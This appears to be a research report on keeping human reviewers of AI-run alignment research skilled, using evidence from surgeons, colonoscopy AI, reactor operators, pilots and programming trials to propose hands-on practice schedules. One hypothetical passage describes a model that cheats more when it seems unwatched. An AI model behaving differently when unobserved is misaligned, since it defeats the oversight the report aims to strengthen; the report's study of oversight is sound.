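The California and Pennsylvania studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Huesch's California study would count a surgeon who spent June replacing heart valves as having taken a break, though the Pennsylvania results suggest that such work keeps a surgeon in practice. Huesch also counted by calendar month. If a surgeon did no bypasses in June, all her July patients were counted as treated after a break, even those she operated on after several weeks back at work. A surgeon who was away from mid-June to mid-July was counted as having taken no break. Both ways of counting would make a real effect harder to detect. Huesch called the study small and exploratory, and wanted more detailed data before anyone ruled out forgetting.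 His result makes it unlikely that a month away is disastrous for an experienced surgeon, but it is compatible with the moderate increase seen in Taiwan.

### Doctors who see patients for part of the year

A researcher in a rotation is more like a doctor who permanently divides her time than a surgeon who takes a break and usually returns to the same full-time job. Hirotaka Kato of Keio University and colleagues compared such doctors in America with those who saw patients on more days. Their study covered 19,170 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in treating patients on hospital wards) and 392,797 emergency admissions of people aged 65 or over between 2011 and 2016. They divided the doctors into four equal groups by the number of days a year they treated patients.

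Among patients of the doctors who worked the fewest days, 10.5% died within 30 days of admission, compared with 10.0%, 9.5% and 9.6% in the next three groups, according to MDedge's *Fewer inpatient work hours linked with worse patient outcomes*. The lowest group averaged 57.6 clinical days a year and the highest 163.3. The difference in deaths between these two groups was nine per 1,000 patients, which the researchers considered clinically significant, according to Keio University's *Study Based on US Medical Big Data Finds Higher Mortality Rates* (2021). The share of patients readmitted within 30 days was almost the same, at 15.3% and 15.2%.

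Kato and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot explain the result. They also found that the groups of doctors treated patients with similar reasons for admission and similar expected mortality. But the doctors themselves may still have differed. As the researchers acknowledged, less capable doctors may choose part-time work while stronger ones stay full-time, in which case the part-time doctors' patients would have done worse however many days those doctors worked. Hockenberry and Helmchen avoided this problem by comparing surgeons with themselves, which Kato's team could not do.

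Some doctors work part-time to look after children, but others do so for research or administration, which is close to the position of a researcher who splits her year. The data did not show why any particular doctor worked part-time. Even if the effect is real, it may not come from fading skill. MDedge lists the researchers' other suggestions: part-time doctors may know less about the latest guidelines, be less familiar with the nurses and support staff, and have other duties on their minds while they treat patients. In the interview *Patient Outcomes May Suffer When Physicians Work Part Time* (2021), Kato said that other researchers needed to confirm the finding in different data and investigate the mechanism.

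The study suggests that a rotation can give staff too little practice over a year even when no single gap is long. A researcher who spends three months of the year running experiments gets about 60 working days of practice, close to the average for the group of doctors with the highest patient mortality. NSF used to allow its visiting grant reviewers even less, 50 research days a year. Both comparisons are rough. Kato and colleagues could count only the days on which a doctor treated a patient in their sample of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, so the true number of clinical days was higher. They also did not distinguish doctors who worked one day every week from those who worked for two months and then stopped, a difference that is crucial for a rotation. Patient mortality did not improve between the third group and the fourth, which suggests that beyond some point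 extra days stop helping.

### Whether working beside an AI counts as practice

The surgeons and hospital doctors lost practice because they were doing other work. Reviewers of AI-run research handle experiments every day, so a manager might reasonably argue that they never stop practising. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now analyse the video and draw a box around anything suspicious.

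Four Polish centres introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 after it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this change was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas did not fall.

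One proposed explanation is that doctors learn to wait for the AI to draw a box around a polyp. In a separate experiment by Troya and colleagues, people who viewed colonoscopy video with AI assistance moved their eyes less. If doctors carry that habit into examinations without AI, they will search less thoroughly. An alignment researcher who is used to agents flagging their own anomalies could likewise read logs less thoroughly.

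The Polish study has serious weaknesses. Zhou notes that patients before and after the change differed in sex and in the use of sedation, and probably in ways nobody recorded. It is also unclear whether patients were assigned to the later unassisted group purely at random. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested workload as another possible cause. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubted that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits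 instead.

If 648 of the 1,382 later examinations were unassisted, the doctors were still working without AI nearly half the time. If they lost skill anyway, even very frequent unaided practice would not be enough to maintain it, which would count against any rotation. A change of habit or a heavier workload is a more plausible explanation. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

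The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study appeared in June 2026 and found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final figure was no better than the first. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after the AI phase, five did better and two did about the same.

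The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. With only six experienced doctors, the Norwegian estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Polish doctors also did their unassisted examinations during months in which they used AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after AI was introduced, although the doctors may have been improving with experience over that time. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

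If the effect is real but temporary, it matters more during an oversight period than after it. A reviewer might be least alert while she works with agents every day, and recover when she runs experiments without them. This would favour full breaks from the agents over hands-on work between reviews, although the evidence for it is one contested study and a plausible explanation of why another study's results differed.

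van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters about the Polish study, argue that it is not necessarily harmful for doctors to practise a task less once a machine does it reliably. It becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities that people need if the machine breaks down or misleads them. They propose scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. They do not propose a frequency, but a laboratory could adopt the separate records immediately, because it can only choose a sensible gap if it knows how its reviewers perform unaided.

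The doctors in the colonoscopy studies all handled the instrument, examined the bowel and decided what to remove themselves. A researcher who reads an agent's finished report does much less of the work, so these studies cannot show that reviewing maintains experimental skill. At best, the Norwegian trial shows that people who still do most of a task can use AI for the rest without an obvious lasting loss of skill. When planning a schedule, it is safer to count as practice only the time a researcher spends building, running and debugging an experiment herself.

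### Rules for licence holders with other jobs

In some jobs, people must have done a minimum amount of recent work to stay qualified. The US government has a recency rule of this kind for people who hold an operator's licence at a nuclear power station but spend most of their time in other posts, such as management or training.

Under *Conditions of licenses*, section 55.53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, which averages between four and five hours a week. Operators who fall short may not resume the work until they have completed at least 40 hours of shift duties under the direction of a licensed operator, in the position they will fill. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all shift handover procedures. A plant representative then certifies that the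 operator's qualifications are current. All operators must also follow a separate requalification programme.

Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations, a person is "actively performing" the job only if they hold a position on the shift crew that requires a licence. A licensed manager who reads the control-room logs every morning gets no credit for it. An equivalent rule in a laboratory would count the experiments a researcher runs but not the ones she approves, however closely she reads them.

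The quarterly limit allows gaps of more than five months. Someone could work seven shifts in the first week of January and the next seven in the last week of June, and still satisfy the rule in both quarters. A laboratory that wants to limit gaps to three months should count back from the present day instead of using calendar quarters.

The regulation gives no reason for these numbers, which look more like they were chosen to fit a staff roster than derived from research on how fast operators forget. The requirement is set in whole shifts per quarter, a period that plants already use for planning. Operators of non-power reactors, such as those used for research, need only four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours to return after a lapse. That is a fourteenth of the quarterly hours, though these operators presumably forget at a similar rate. The lower requirement makes sense as a judgement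 about risk, because the plants are simpler and an accident would do less harm. The rule is therefore best read as a long-standing custom in an industry where mistakes can do great harm. It shows that an employer can run such a system among people with other full-time duties, but it isn't evidence that 56 hours is enough or that 30 would be too few.

### A working limit for research staff

The evidence supports a gap of one to three months between experiments for reviewers whose approval can decide whether a laboratory treats a system as safe. Huesch found no significant increase in deaths after a one-month gap, though the Taiwanese surgeons were already doing worse after two weeks. The US government uses a three-month period for reactor operators, based on custom. A laboratory might allow other reviewers up to six months if it tests their skills and shortens the gap if those skills decline.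 Six months is slightly more than the longest gap an active operator could take under the quarterly rule. None of these studies or rules supports a gap of a year, though they don't prove that a year is harmful.

The 20-person team described earlier, in which everyone reviewed for nine months and then ran experiments for three, would exceed the three-month limit by six months. Alternating three months of review with one month of experiments would keep the same proportions, but it would triple the number of changeovers, and a month may be too short to complete a worthwhile experiment.

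If anything, the evidence favours frequent practice over long blocks. The losses among surgeons began within days, and a reactor operator can meet the quarterly requirement with one shift every two weeks. A researcher who spends half a day each week running a small experiment by hand would never go more than a week without practice. However, she would have fewer days of practice in a year than the hospital doctors with the worst results, and she would constantly be under pressure to spend the time on reviews instead. A laboratory can combine the two approaches, with a few hours of hands-on work each week during an oversight period and a longer hands-on period every few months. The weekly hours would justify leaning towards the longer end of the range.

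Surgery is an imperfect guide to these numbers. A surgeon has to notice a bleeding vessel within seconds and can't stop to look something up. A reviewer can reread the code, run it again or ask a colleague, so a small loss of sharpness should do less damage. Reviewers also spend their time away from experiments on related work, which may slow the loss, as other operations did for the surgeons in Pennsylvania. But surgeons learn within days whether a patient has survived, and a reviewer may get no such feedback.

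The studies measured how well people did a job after time away from that same job, but a laboratory needs to know how well people check experiments after time away from running them. The two abilities may fade at different speeds. A reviewer might forget the commands for launching a training run within weeks and still recognise a confounded comparison ten years later. In that case, a limit based on studies of surgeons would be far too strict.

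Shift work differs from research mainly in how slowly it changes. An operator who returns to a reactor after three months will find mostly the same controls and procedures. Research agents change much faster, as OpenAI's success rates for 2026 suggest. A researcher who returns to experiments after half a year may remember everything but not know the current tools or the mistakes the latest agents tend to make. Changes in the tools may therefore limit the time away from experiments more than forgetting does, and a laboratory should shorten its oversight periods when it replaces the agents or the software they run on.

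## How long each hands-on period must last

A researcher who returns to experiments after several months of reviewing has to relearn what she has forgotten and learn what has changed. Relearning a skill is usually faster than learning it the first time, but catching up on changes may not be. The hands-on period must be long enough for her to do both and then enough real work to learn something useful for reviewing.

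### Relearning and catching up

In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them without a mistake, waited, and then timed himself learning the same lists again. After a month, relearning still took about a fifth less time than the first learning. The usual explanation is that people often fail to retrieve a memory they still have, so a little practice brings back more than they practised. A returning expert also remembers what good work looks like, notices her mistakes and avoids the dead ends she explored as a beginner.

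An experimenter returning to hands-on work can probably relearn commands and file formats within hours, since she can look them up. Her sense of what a normal result looks like probably takes longer to recover. For example, she may once have been able to tell at a glance that a model's refusal rate on a certain test was too low for the test to be working. She learned this by seeing many results and later finding out which were wrong, so she can refresh it only as fast as new results arrive. This is an inference from how people acquire such judgement, since Ebbinghaus studied memory for syllables, which requires none.

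Catching up, unlike relearning, means learning things the researcher never knew. If the laboratory has replaced its evaluation software while she was away, she has to learn the new software as a beginner. Her background will help, but her old habits may mislead her. The time she needs to catch up depends on how much has changed, whereas relearning time depends mainly on how long she was away.

### Pilots returning from desk jobs

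Air forces regularly send pilots to staff posts and later put them back in the cockpit. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Guidance Memorandum to AFMAN 11-202 Volume 1, Aircrew Training* (2024) updated a manual from 2019 that bases retraining on the length of the absence. These are the requirements for people coming from a non-flying post:

| Time since qualification lapsed | Retraining required |
|---|---|
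| Under 39 months | All training that is overdue, anything the squadron commander adds, and an evaluation; a short formal course can replace this for some aircraft |
| 39 months to 8 years | A longer formal course and a flight evaluation |
| More than 8 years | The longest formal course and a flight evaluation |

The 39 months are counted from when a periodic evaluation expires, or from when some required kind of flying is more than six months overdue, rather than from the day a pilot stops flying. A pilot can therefore spend over three years at a desk and return without having to take the formal course. Pilots coming from another flying post get an extra year before the course becomes compulsory, presumably because flying one aircraft slows the loss of skill in another. The manual gives no reason for the 39 months, which may reflect a three-year staff tour plus a margin. Like the quarterly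 rule for reactor operators, this rule is evidence of what an employer finds workable rather than of how fast people forget.

The U.S. Air Force also separates relearning old skills from catching up on changes. Pilots requalify when they return to a familiar aircraft, but take "difference training" when they move to a different version of it, and this becomes a formal course if the versions differ enough. When a whole unit changes aircraft, everyone normally takes a qualification course, however recently they flew the old one. A laboratory that adopts new agents could likewise train all its staff on them, including those who never stopped running experiments. Staff would then have less to catch up on during each hands-on period.

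*Independent Review and Assessment of the Air Force Ready Aircrew Program* (Walsh, Taylor and Ausink, 2019) draws on the training plan of three F-16 squadrons at Shaw Air Force Base to estimate how long pilots take to regain full proficiency. Pilots who arrive from another F-16 flying post are supposed to regain flight lead status, which allows them to lead a formation, within 30 days and their other qualifications within 60. A pilot training as a flight lead for the first time has 90 days and must complete 12 flights and five simulator missions.

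Commanders can shorten the programme for returning pilots, but nobody records by how much, so Walsh and colleagues assumed half in their computer model. That figure is not a measurement of relearning. The arriving pilots had also been flying F-16s elsewhere, so someone coming from a desk would presumably need longer than 30 days. Still, even experienced pilots who never stopped flying get a month to settle into a new squadron, so settling in would probably take up a good part of a one-month hands-on period at a laboratory.

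### What counts as experience

Until 2018, the US Air Force generally considered fighter pilots experienced after 500 hours in their main fighter, or after 100 if they were already experienced in another fighter. Hours were easy to count, but the training experts surveyed for *Absorbing and Developing Qualified Fighter Pilots* (Marken, Taylor and colleagues, 2007) also gave weight to time in advanced simulators, and combat posts required different experience from staff posts.

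Flight hours could be a misleading measure of experience when pilots deployed. For pilots at Shaw, the average flight lasted 1.4 hours at the home base and 3.7 hours on deployment, where they might fly only one or a few types of mission. When Walsh and colleagues added deployments to their model, new pilots became "experienced" after 21.7 months instead of 26.5, even though they had practised a narrower range of missions. In February 2018 the Air Force changed the definition to require a certain number of flights and completion of flight-lead training. The simulations suggested that pilots might take longer to qualify under this definition.

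A laboratory that required eight weeks of experiments a year and counted only the weeks would repeat the original mistake. A researcher could satisfy the rule by spending all eight weeks watching one training run and restarting it when it crashed. She might never design a test or decide what a result meant, which are the parts of the work a reviewer has to judge.

### Surgeons who need harder cases

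US military surgeons have to be ready to treat badly wounded soldiers at short notice, but in peacetime many work in hospitals that see few such patients. The Uniformed Services University and the American College of Surgeons developed a score to measure surgeons' readiness. It covers more than 2,000 procedure codes and gives a surgeon points for each operation based on how relevant the skills involved are to a deployed surgeon's work. The threshold for general surgeons corresponds to the 70th percentile of surgical volume, judged against the points that deployed teams earned in 2011, the busiest year of the recent wars, according to the Uniformed Services University's *‘KSA’ metrics will improve military surgeons’ readiness* (2021).

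The threshold is 14,000 points a year, and how fast a surgeon reaches it depends heavily on the type of operation. The totals in *Changes in Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* (Schoenfeld, Ho and colleagues, 2023) work out to about 146 points for removing an appendix and 67 for repairing a groin hernia. A surgeon could reach the threshold with about 96 appendix operations or 209 hernia repairs.

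Few military surgeons reach it. *Analysis of Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* (Dalton, Remick and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of general surgeons who did so fell from 16.7% in 2015 to 10.1% in 2019. Over the same period, the number of operations that earned points in military hospitals fell by about a quarter. The pandemic caused a further drop. Between March and September 2020, points earned in military hospitals for a selection of common operations were 36% below the average for the same months of the previous three years. Schoenfeld and colleagues note that their figures leave out operations that military surgeons perform off duty or through partnerships with civilian hospitals.

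Sheldon, Bozzay and Brown (2023), in *Case Volume and Readiness to Deploy*, studied nine surgeons at a military hospital whose leaders encouraged them to operate elsewhere as well, through formal training agreements and off-duty jobs. In 2021 the surgeons did a third of their operations outside the hospital, although deployments and military training also took them away for ten weeks on average. Three of the nine met the threshold through work at their own hospital alone. Including outside work brought that number to seven and raised the average score by 56%. This part-time arrangement seems to have given the surgeons more practice, but with only nine surgeons at one hospital, the study is closer to a case study than a test.

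Full-time postings to busy hospitals raise surgeons' readiness scores further. *Readiness accelerators for military general surgeons* (2026) examined a fellowship in trauma and emergency surgery that includes a 12-month operating year. Every fellow who completed the year reached the military threshold, 93% of them within six months. The fellows averaged about 240 procedures each, slightly fewer than the 261 a year at Sheldon's hospital. Yet the median fellow scored 25,464 points, while Sheldon's surgeons averaged 17,765 with their outside work included. The comparison is rough because the fellows' median covers only 73 of the 102 whose procedures were counted, but it suggests that the fellows scored higher because of the kinds of operation they did, not the number.

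A quarter of the 73 fellows scored about 7,100 points or less, well below 14,000, so the 100% pass rate must either exclude those with incomplete years or be based on a different threshold. The fellows were also in advanced training, and surgeons returning to a skill they once had might progress faster.

More importantly, none of these studies followed surgeons into a deployment to see whether their patients did better. The score is calculated from operations performed, so sending a surgeon to a busy hospital raises it almost by definition. Similarly, a laboratory's count of completed experiments would show that researchers had practised, but not that they had become better reviewers.

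There is some evidence that the difficulty of hands-on work matters more than the quantity. *Impact of International Department of Defense Surgical Missions* surveyed 47 people who had taken part in such missions. Those who had handled more complex cases rated their own readiness higher (p = 0.002), but the number of cases had no significant relationship with perceived readiness (p = 0.109). The survey relied on self-ratings, and with only 47 respondents it could easily have missed a moderate effect of quantity.

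A related weakness of short courses is that they can lack real cases. Navy surgical teams prepare for deployment with an 11-day course of lectures and practice on mannequins and cadavers, followed by training in realistic settings such as a ship simulator. *Preparing Austere Maritime Surgical Teams for Deployment During the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Vicente, Ugochukwu and colleagues, 2021) reports that students consistently praised the second part for improving communication and teamwork. But the deployed team and several earlier ones named the lack of real trauma, burn and intensive-care patients as the main gap in their preparation. The paper had no objective data on outcomes, so this is the trainees' professional judgement. If they are right, a two-week course of exercises could help a returning researcher catch up with new tools, but it would not replace a real experiment with an unknown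 answer.

### One project from question to conclusion

The experience of pilots and surgeons suggests defining a hands-on period by the work it contains. A researcher whose job is to judge whole experiments should complete at least one project herself, from choosing a question through designing, building and running a test to deciding what the result supports. If she only designs, builds and runs the test, she gets no practice at the decisions that most often determine whether a convincing result is correct.

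The project should also include at least one failure that she has to diagnose. Suppose she finds that a model cheats more often when nobody seems to be watching. She then notices that the "unwatched" prompts are also longer, rebuilds the test with prompts of equal length and finds that half the difference has disappeared. She learns more about reviewing from those few days than from an experiment that works the first time, because she sees how a false result looks to the person who produced it. The plan needs some slack because no one can predict when a failure will happen.

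No published study gives the length of such a project. The figures below are rough estimates for one experienced researcher running a small evaluation without training a new model. A laboratory should replace them with figures from its own project records.

| Stage | Working days, coding by hand | Working days, agents write the code |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up on tools and recent findings | 4 | 4 |
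| Choosing the question and designing the test | 5 | 5 |
| Building the test environment and the code | 10 | 2 |
| Running the experiment | 5 | 4 |
| Diagnosing a failure and running it again | 8 | 5 |
| Reading transcripts and analysing results | 5 | 3 |
| Writing up and discussing the conclusion | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 25 |

On these estimates, the project takes eight weeks by hand and five with agents. Agents save time mainly on building and don't help much with choosing a question. She still has to wait for results and read enough transcripts to know what the model did. If she also let agents diagnose the failure and analyse the results, she could finish in perhaps three weeks, but she would be back to supervising.

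The five-week version also gives her less practice, including less of the incidental learning that the Anthropic engineers missed. It therefore makes sense to keep the period at eight weeks even if agents do the coding. She can then spend the remaining three weeks on a harder failure or a second, smaller experiment. Research that involves training a model can take several months, so a laboratory would have to plan a longer period for it or choose a different project.

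Eight-week periods leave much less time for review if the gaps between them are short. With three months of review between periods, a researcher would spend 38% of her time on experiments, and a team of 20 would have only about 12 people reviewing at a time. With six months, she would spend 24% of her time on experiments, and about 15 people would be reviewing. The shorter gap is therefore realistic only for the few reviewers whose approval matters most, and the others would have to rely more on weekly practice between periods.

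### Full-time blocks or a weekly share

Setting aside part of each week for experiments avoids handovers and long gaps, but a researcher who relies on this arrangement will struggle to finish a project. At one day a week, the 40-day project would take 40 weeks, and even the 25-day version would take about six months. At half a day a week, the 40-day project would take more than a year and a half, and by then the laboratory would probably have replaced the model she was testing.

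These figures assume that she can pick up exactly where she stopped. If she needs an hour each time to remember what she was doing and why, she loses an eighth of a full day and a quarter of a half-day. A day or less of hands-on work each week therefore suits small tasks better, such as repeating one comparison from an agent's report by hand. It may preserve a skill that a longer block has restored, but it gives little practice at taking a project from start to finish.

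Regular practice alongside a desk job suits flying better than it suits alignment research. Experienced F-16 pilots in supervisory or staff posts who continue to fly must complete five flights and two simulator missions a month, compared with eight and three for experienced front-line pilots. The Air Force accordingly expects less of them. Walsh and colleagues explain that they have to stay familiar with all their unit's missions but proficient in only some. A pilot can prepare, fly and review a complete mission in a day or so, whereas an alignment experiment rarely fits into a day.

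The F-16 squadrons also show how other demands reduce practice time. In the model, squadrons scheduled formal upgrade training first and used the remaining flights for ordinary practice. Even in the simplest case, with no exercises or deployments, experienced front-line pilots averaged 7.5 flights a month when they needed eight. The shortfall was small, but it affected pilots whose main job is flying and whose quota is an official requirement. A reviewer with one protected day a week for hands-on work has a much weaker claim to that time.

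### Google's cap on operational work

Google protects such time for its site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. Part of their job is operational work, such as answering alerts, handling tickets and doing repetitive manual tasks. Google caps this work at 50% of an engineer's time and reserves the rest for engineering projects, according to its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. If operational work exceeds the cap, a team can send some of it back to the developers who built the service.

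Google gives reasons for the rule but no controlled test of it. The main aim was to stop manual work from growing along with the company's services and crowding out the engineering that would automate it. The book reports that in internal surveys engineers spent about a third of their time on repetitive operational work, although some reported as much as 80%. The average suggests that a company can keep to such a cap overall, though some individuals may still far exceed it. These figures don't show whether engineers with more project time kept skills that others lost. A laboratory should therefore copy the rule to protect time, not because half has been shown to be the right share.

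Google expects engineers to split their time equally between operational and other work, but it averages the split over several quarters or a year because operational work comes in bursts and engineers take turns being on call. A laboratory could likewise set an annual share of experimental work and let researchers do most of it in blocks. An annual share of 20% would cover one 40-day project, done full-time over eight weeks, and leave a little over two weeks' worth of days for smaller practice tasks. If the laboratory instead adopted Google's equal split and applied it every week, a researcher could finish the same project in 16 weeks, but the team would lose half of her review time for as long as the rule applied.

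The option to send work back is arguably more important than the cap's exact percentage, because reviewers can keep their protected time only if someone has the authority to let agents' projects wait, reassign them to other reviewers, or slow the agents down.

### When interruptions make a weekly share worthless

Setting aside one day a week for experiments stops being useful when interruptions prevent a researcher from following a problem through. The clearest case is when urgent reviews regularly take that day. If she loses every second session, the rest are two weeks apart, and she may spend much of each one working out where she left off.

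Short hands-on periods can also fail in a less obvious way, when someone else solves the problem between sessions. Suppose a researcher's weekly hands-on day is Tuesday, and her experiment fails that evening. If an agent finds the fault on Wednesday and has the results ready by the following Tuesday, the project makes good progress, but she misses the diagnosis. She then spends her protected day reviewing, even though her timesheet records it as hands-on work. The same happens if a full run takes longer than her session and a colleague handles whatever goes wrong overnight.

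A laboratory can detect both problems by logging which protected days took place and who diagnosed each failure. As a rule of thumb, it should replace the weekly share with a full-time block if, over three months, more than a quarter of the days are lost or the researcher has not finished even a small experiment. These limits are judgement calls, and a laboratory with very short experiments could set stricter ones.

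Full-time blocks can also be interrupted. The US Air Force requires people who requalify in their own unit to put training ahead of other duties, and their training plan must set a maximum gap between training flights. Supervisors, however, may continue their normal duties as time permits. In a laboratory, that exception would cover the senior reviewers who get the most urgent requests and whose decisions matter most. If the laboratory can't release one of them for eight weeks, two four-week blocks on the same project would be better than eight weeks of constant interruptions, as long as the break between blocks is short and nobody works on the project while she is away.

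## Choosing the work for a hands-on period

Staff can spend weeks running experiments without practicing the skills they need as reviewers, so a laboratory has to choose the work carefully. It can start with the faults that expert reviewers find in AI-run research and work out what practice would help other people find them.

### What expert reviewers caught

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for processors. Each had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions as if they were conference submissions.

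The agents did the engineering themselves, apart from one bug in their software that the researchers had to patch. The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was whether researchers can measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. The agent chose five traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, trained models on text in each style, and counted words typical of that style to see how far the models had changed. The reviewer thought the agent had hand-picked the traits, and noted that the results did not extend to a set of ten. The word count may also have been circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words even if nothing else about it has changed. The agent had also left out a control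 model trained on ordinary instructions, which would show how much of the change came from training of any kind.

The other agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen also asked why the agent had rewritten a rival method when the original code was public. He pointed out that the agent's own alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

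Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, so they could accept each negative result but still reject the conclusion. This is an example of hands-on experience helping a reviewer, but it is only an anecdote because nobody asked a reviewer without that experience to judge the same paper.

The agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewing tools, which found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, including the hand-picked traits and the sweeping negative conclusion. But the tools listed these among many minor objections, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding caveats where they should have redesigned the experiment. The human reviewers' main contribution was to recognise which faults were fatal.

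The study covers only two papers. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. When they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in similar ways, although it did find and use real data. Newer models may do better still, so the scores will go out of date as a measure of what agents can do sooner than the faults will as a guide to what reviewers should practise.

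### Matching the work to the skill

These reviews suggest six skills for a hands-on period to exercise:

| Skill | A fault it helps to catch | Work that exercises it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing a testable question | A few failed attempts presented as proof that nothing works | Write down, before any run, which result would count against the idea |
| Building a fair comparison | No control trained on ordinary instructions | Add the missing control to an agent's experiment and run it |
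| Debugging | A rival method that loses because of an error in the rewritten code | Trace a failed run to its cause without asking an agent for the answer |
| Reading raw outputs | A word count that rewards vocabulary rather than behaviour | Score 50 replies by hand and compare the scores with the automatic ones |
| Distrusting a result that looks too good | An alarm that works well only on artificial data | Repeat a striking result with new data and new random seeds |
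| Knowing when to stop | Promising ideas abandoned after one weak test | Set a date and a criterion for dropping an approach, then make the decision |

A researcher can practise each of the middle four in a day or two. Framing a question and knowing when to stop take longer, because she learns whether she chose well only after working with the choice for a while. The agents were poor at knowing when to stop. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and tried no new ones in the remaining 110.

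### Four levels of AI help

The same project can exercise nearly all of these skills or almost none, depending on how much of it the researcher gives to an AI:

| Level of AI help | What the AI does | What the researcher still practises |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything, including syntax that she may never need as a reviewer |
| Questions only | Explains concepts and tools | Design, coding, debugging, reading outputs and drawing conclusions |
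| AI writes the code | Turns her design into code | Framing the question, designing the comparison and reading outputs; debugging only if she reserves it for herself |
| AI runs the project | Plans, codes, runs and reports | Choosing the question and judging the report, as in an oversight period |

The best evidence on these levels comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial that Anthropic publicised early that year. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts.

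According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the difference is statistically significant either way (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. People without AI ran into a median of three errors while they worked, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that solving those errors taught them.

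How people used the assistant mattered at least as much as whether they had it. The seven participants who asked it only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. Three who asked for explanations along with code averaged 68%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. Scores were far lower for the four who delegated everything (39%), the four who gradually slid into delegating (35%) and the four who kept asking the assistant to find or check for errors (24%). This last group was also the slowest. The groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, more capable programmers may simply have asked better questions. Anthropic does not claim that the approach caused the scores.

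The trial tested learning among people who had never used Trio, so its results cannot show whether an expert who delegates her work loses a skill she already has. They apply best to the part of a hands-on period in which a researcher catches up on new tools. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, and more than half of all participants had been coding for at least seven years.

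The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and evidence on how long such a gap lasts is mixed. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a comparison of 55 students, those with AI did better on a coding task but remembered less of it, and the memory gap was about as wide 48 hours later (39% against 52%). *It's Complicated* (2026) describes a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 that found no significant difference in overall correctness, either immediately or a week later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several experiments of this kind and concludes that they do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

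Using AI may reduce persistence as well as knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems with or without AI. Those who had used it did worse and gave up more readily once they had to work without it. Solving fractions is very different from alignment research, but a reviewer who gives up early on a puzzling result is likely to miss its cause.

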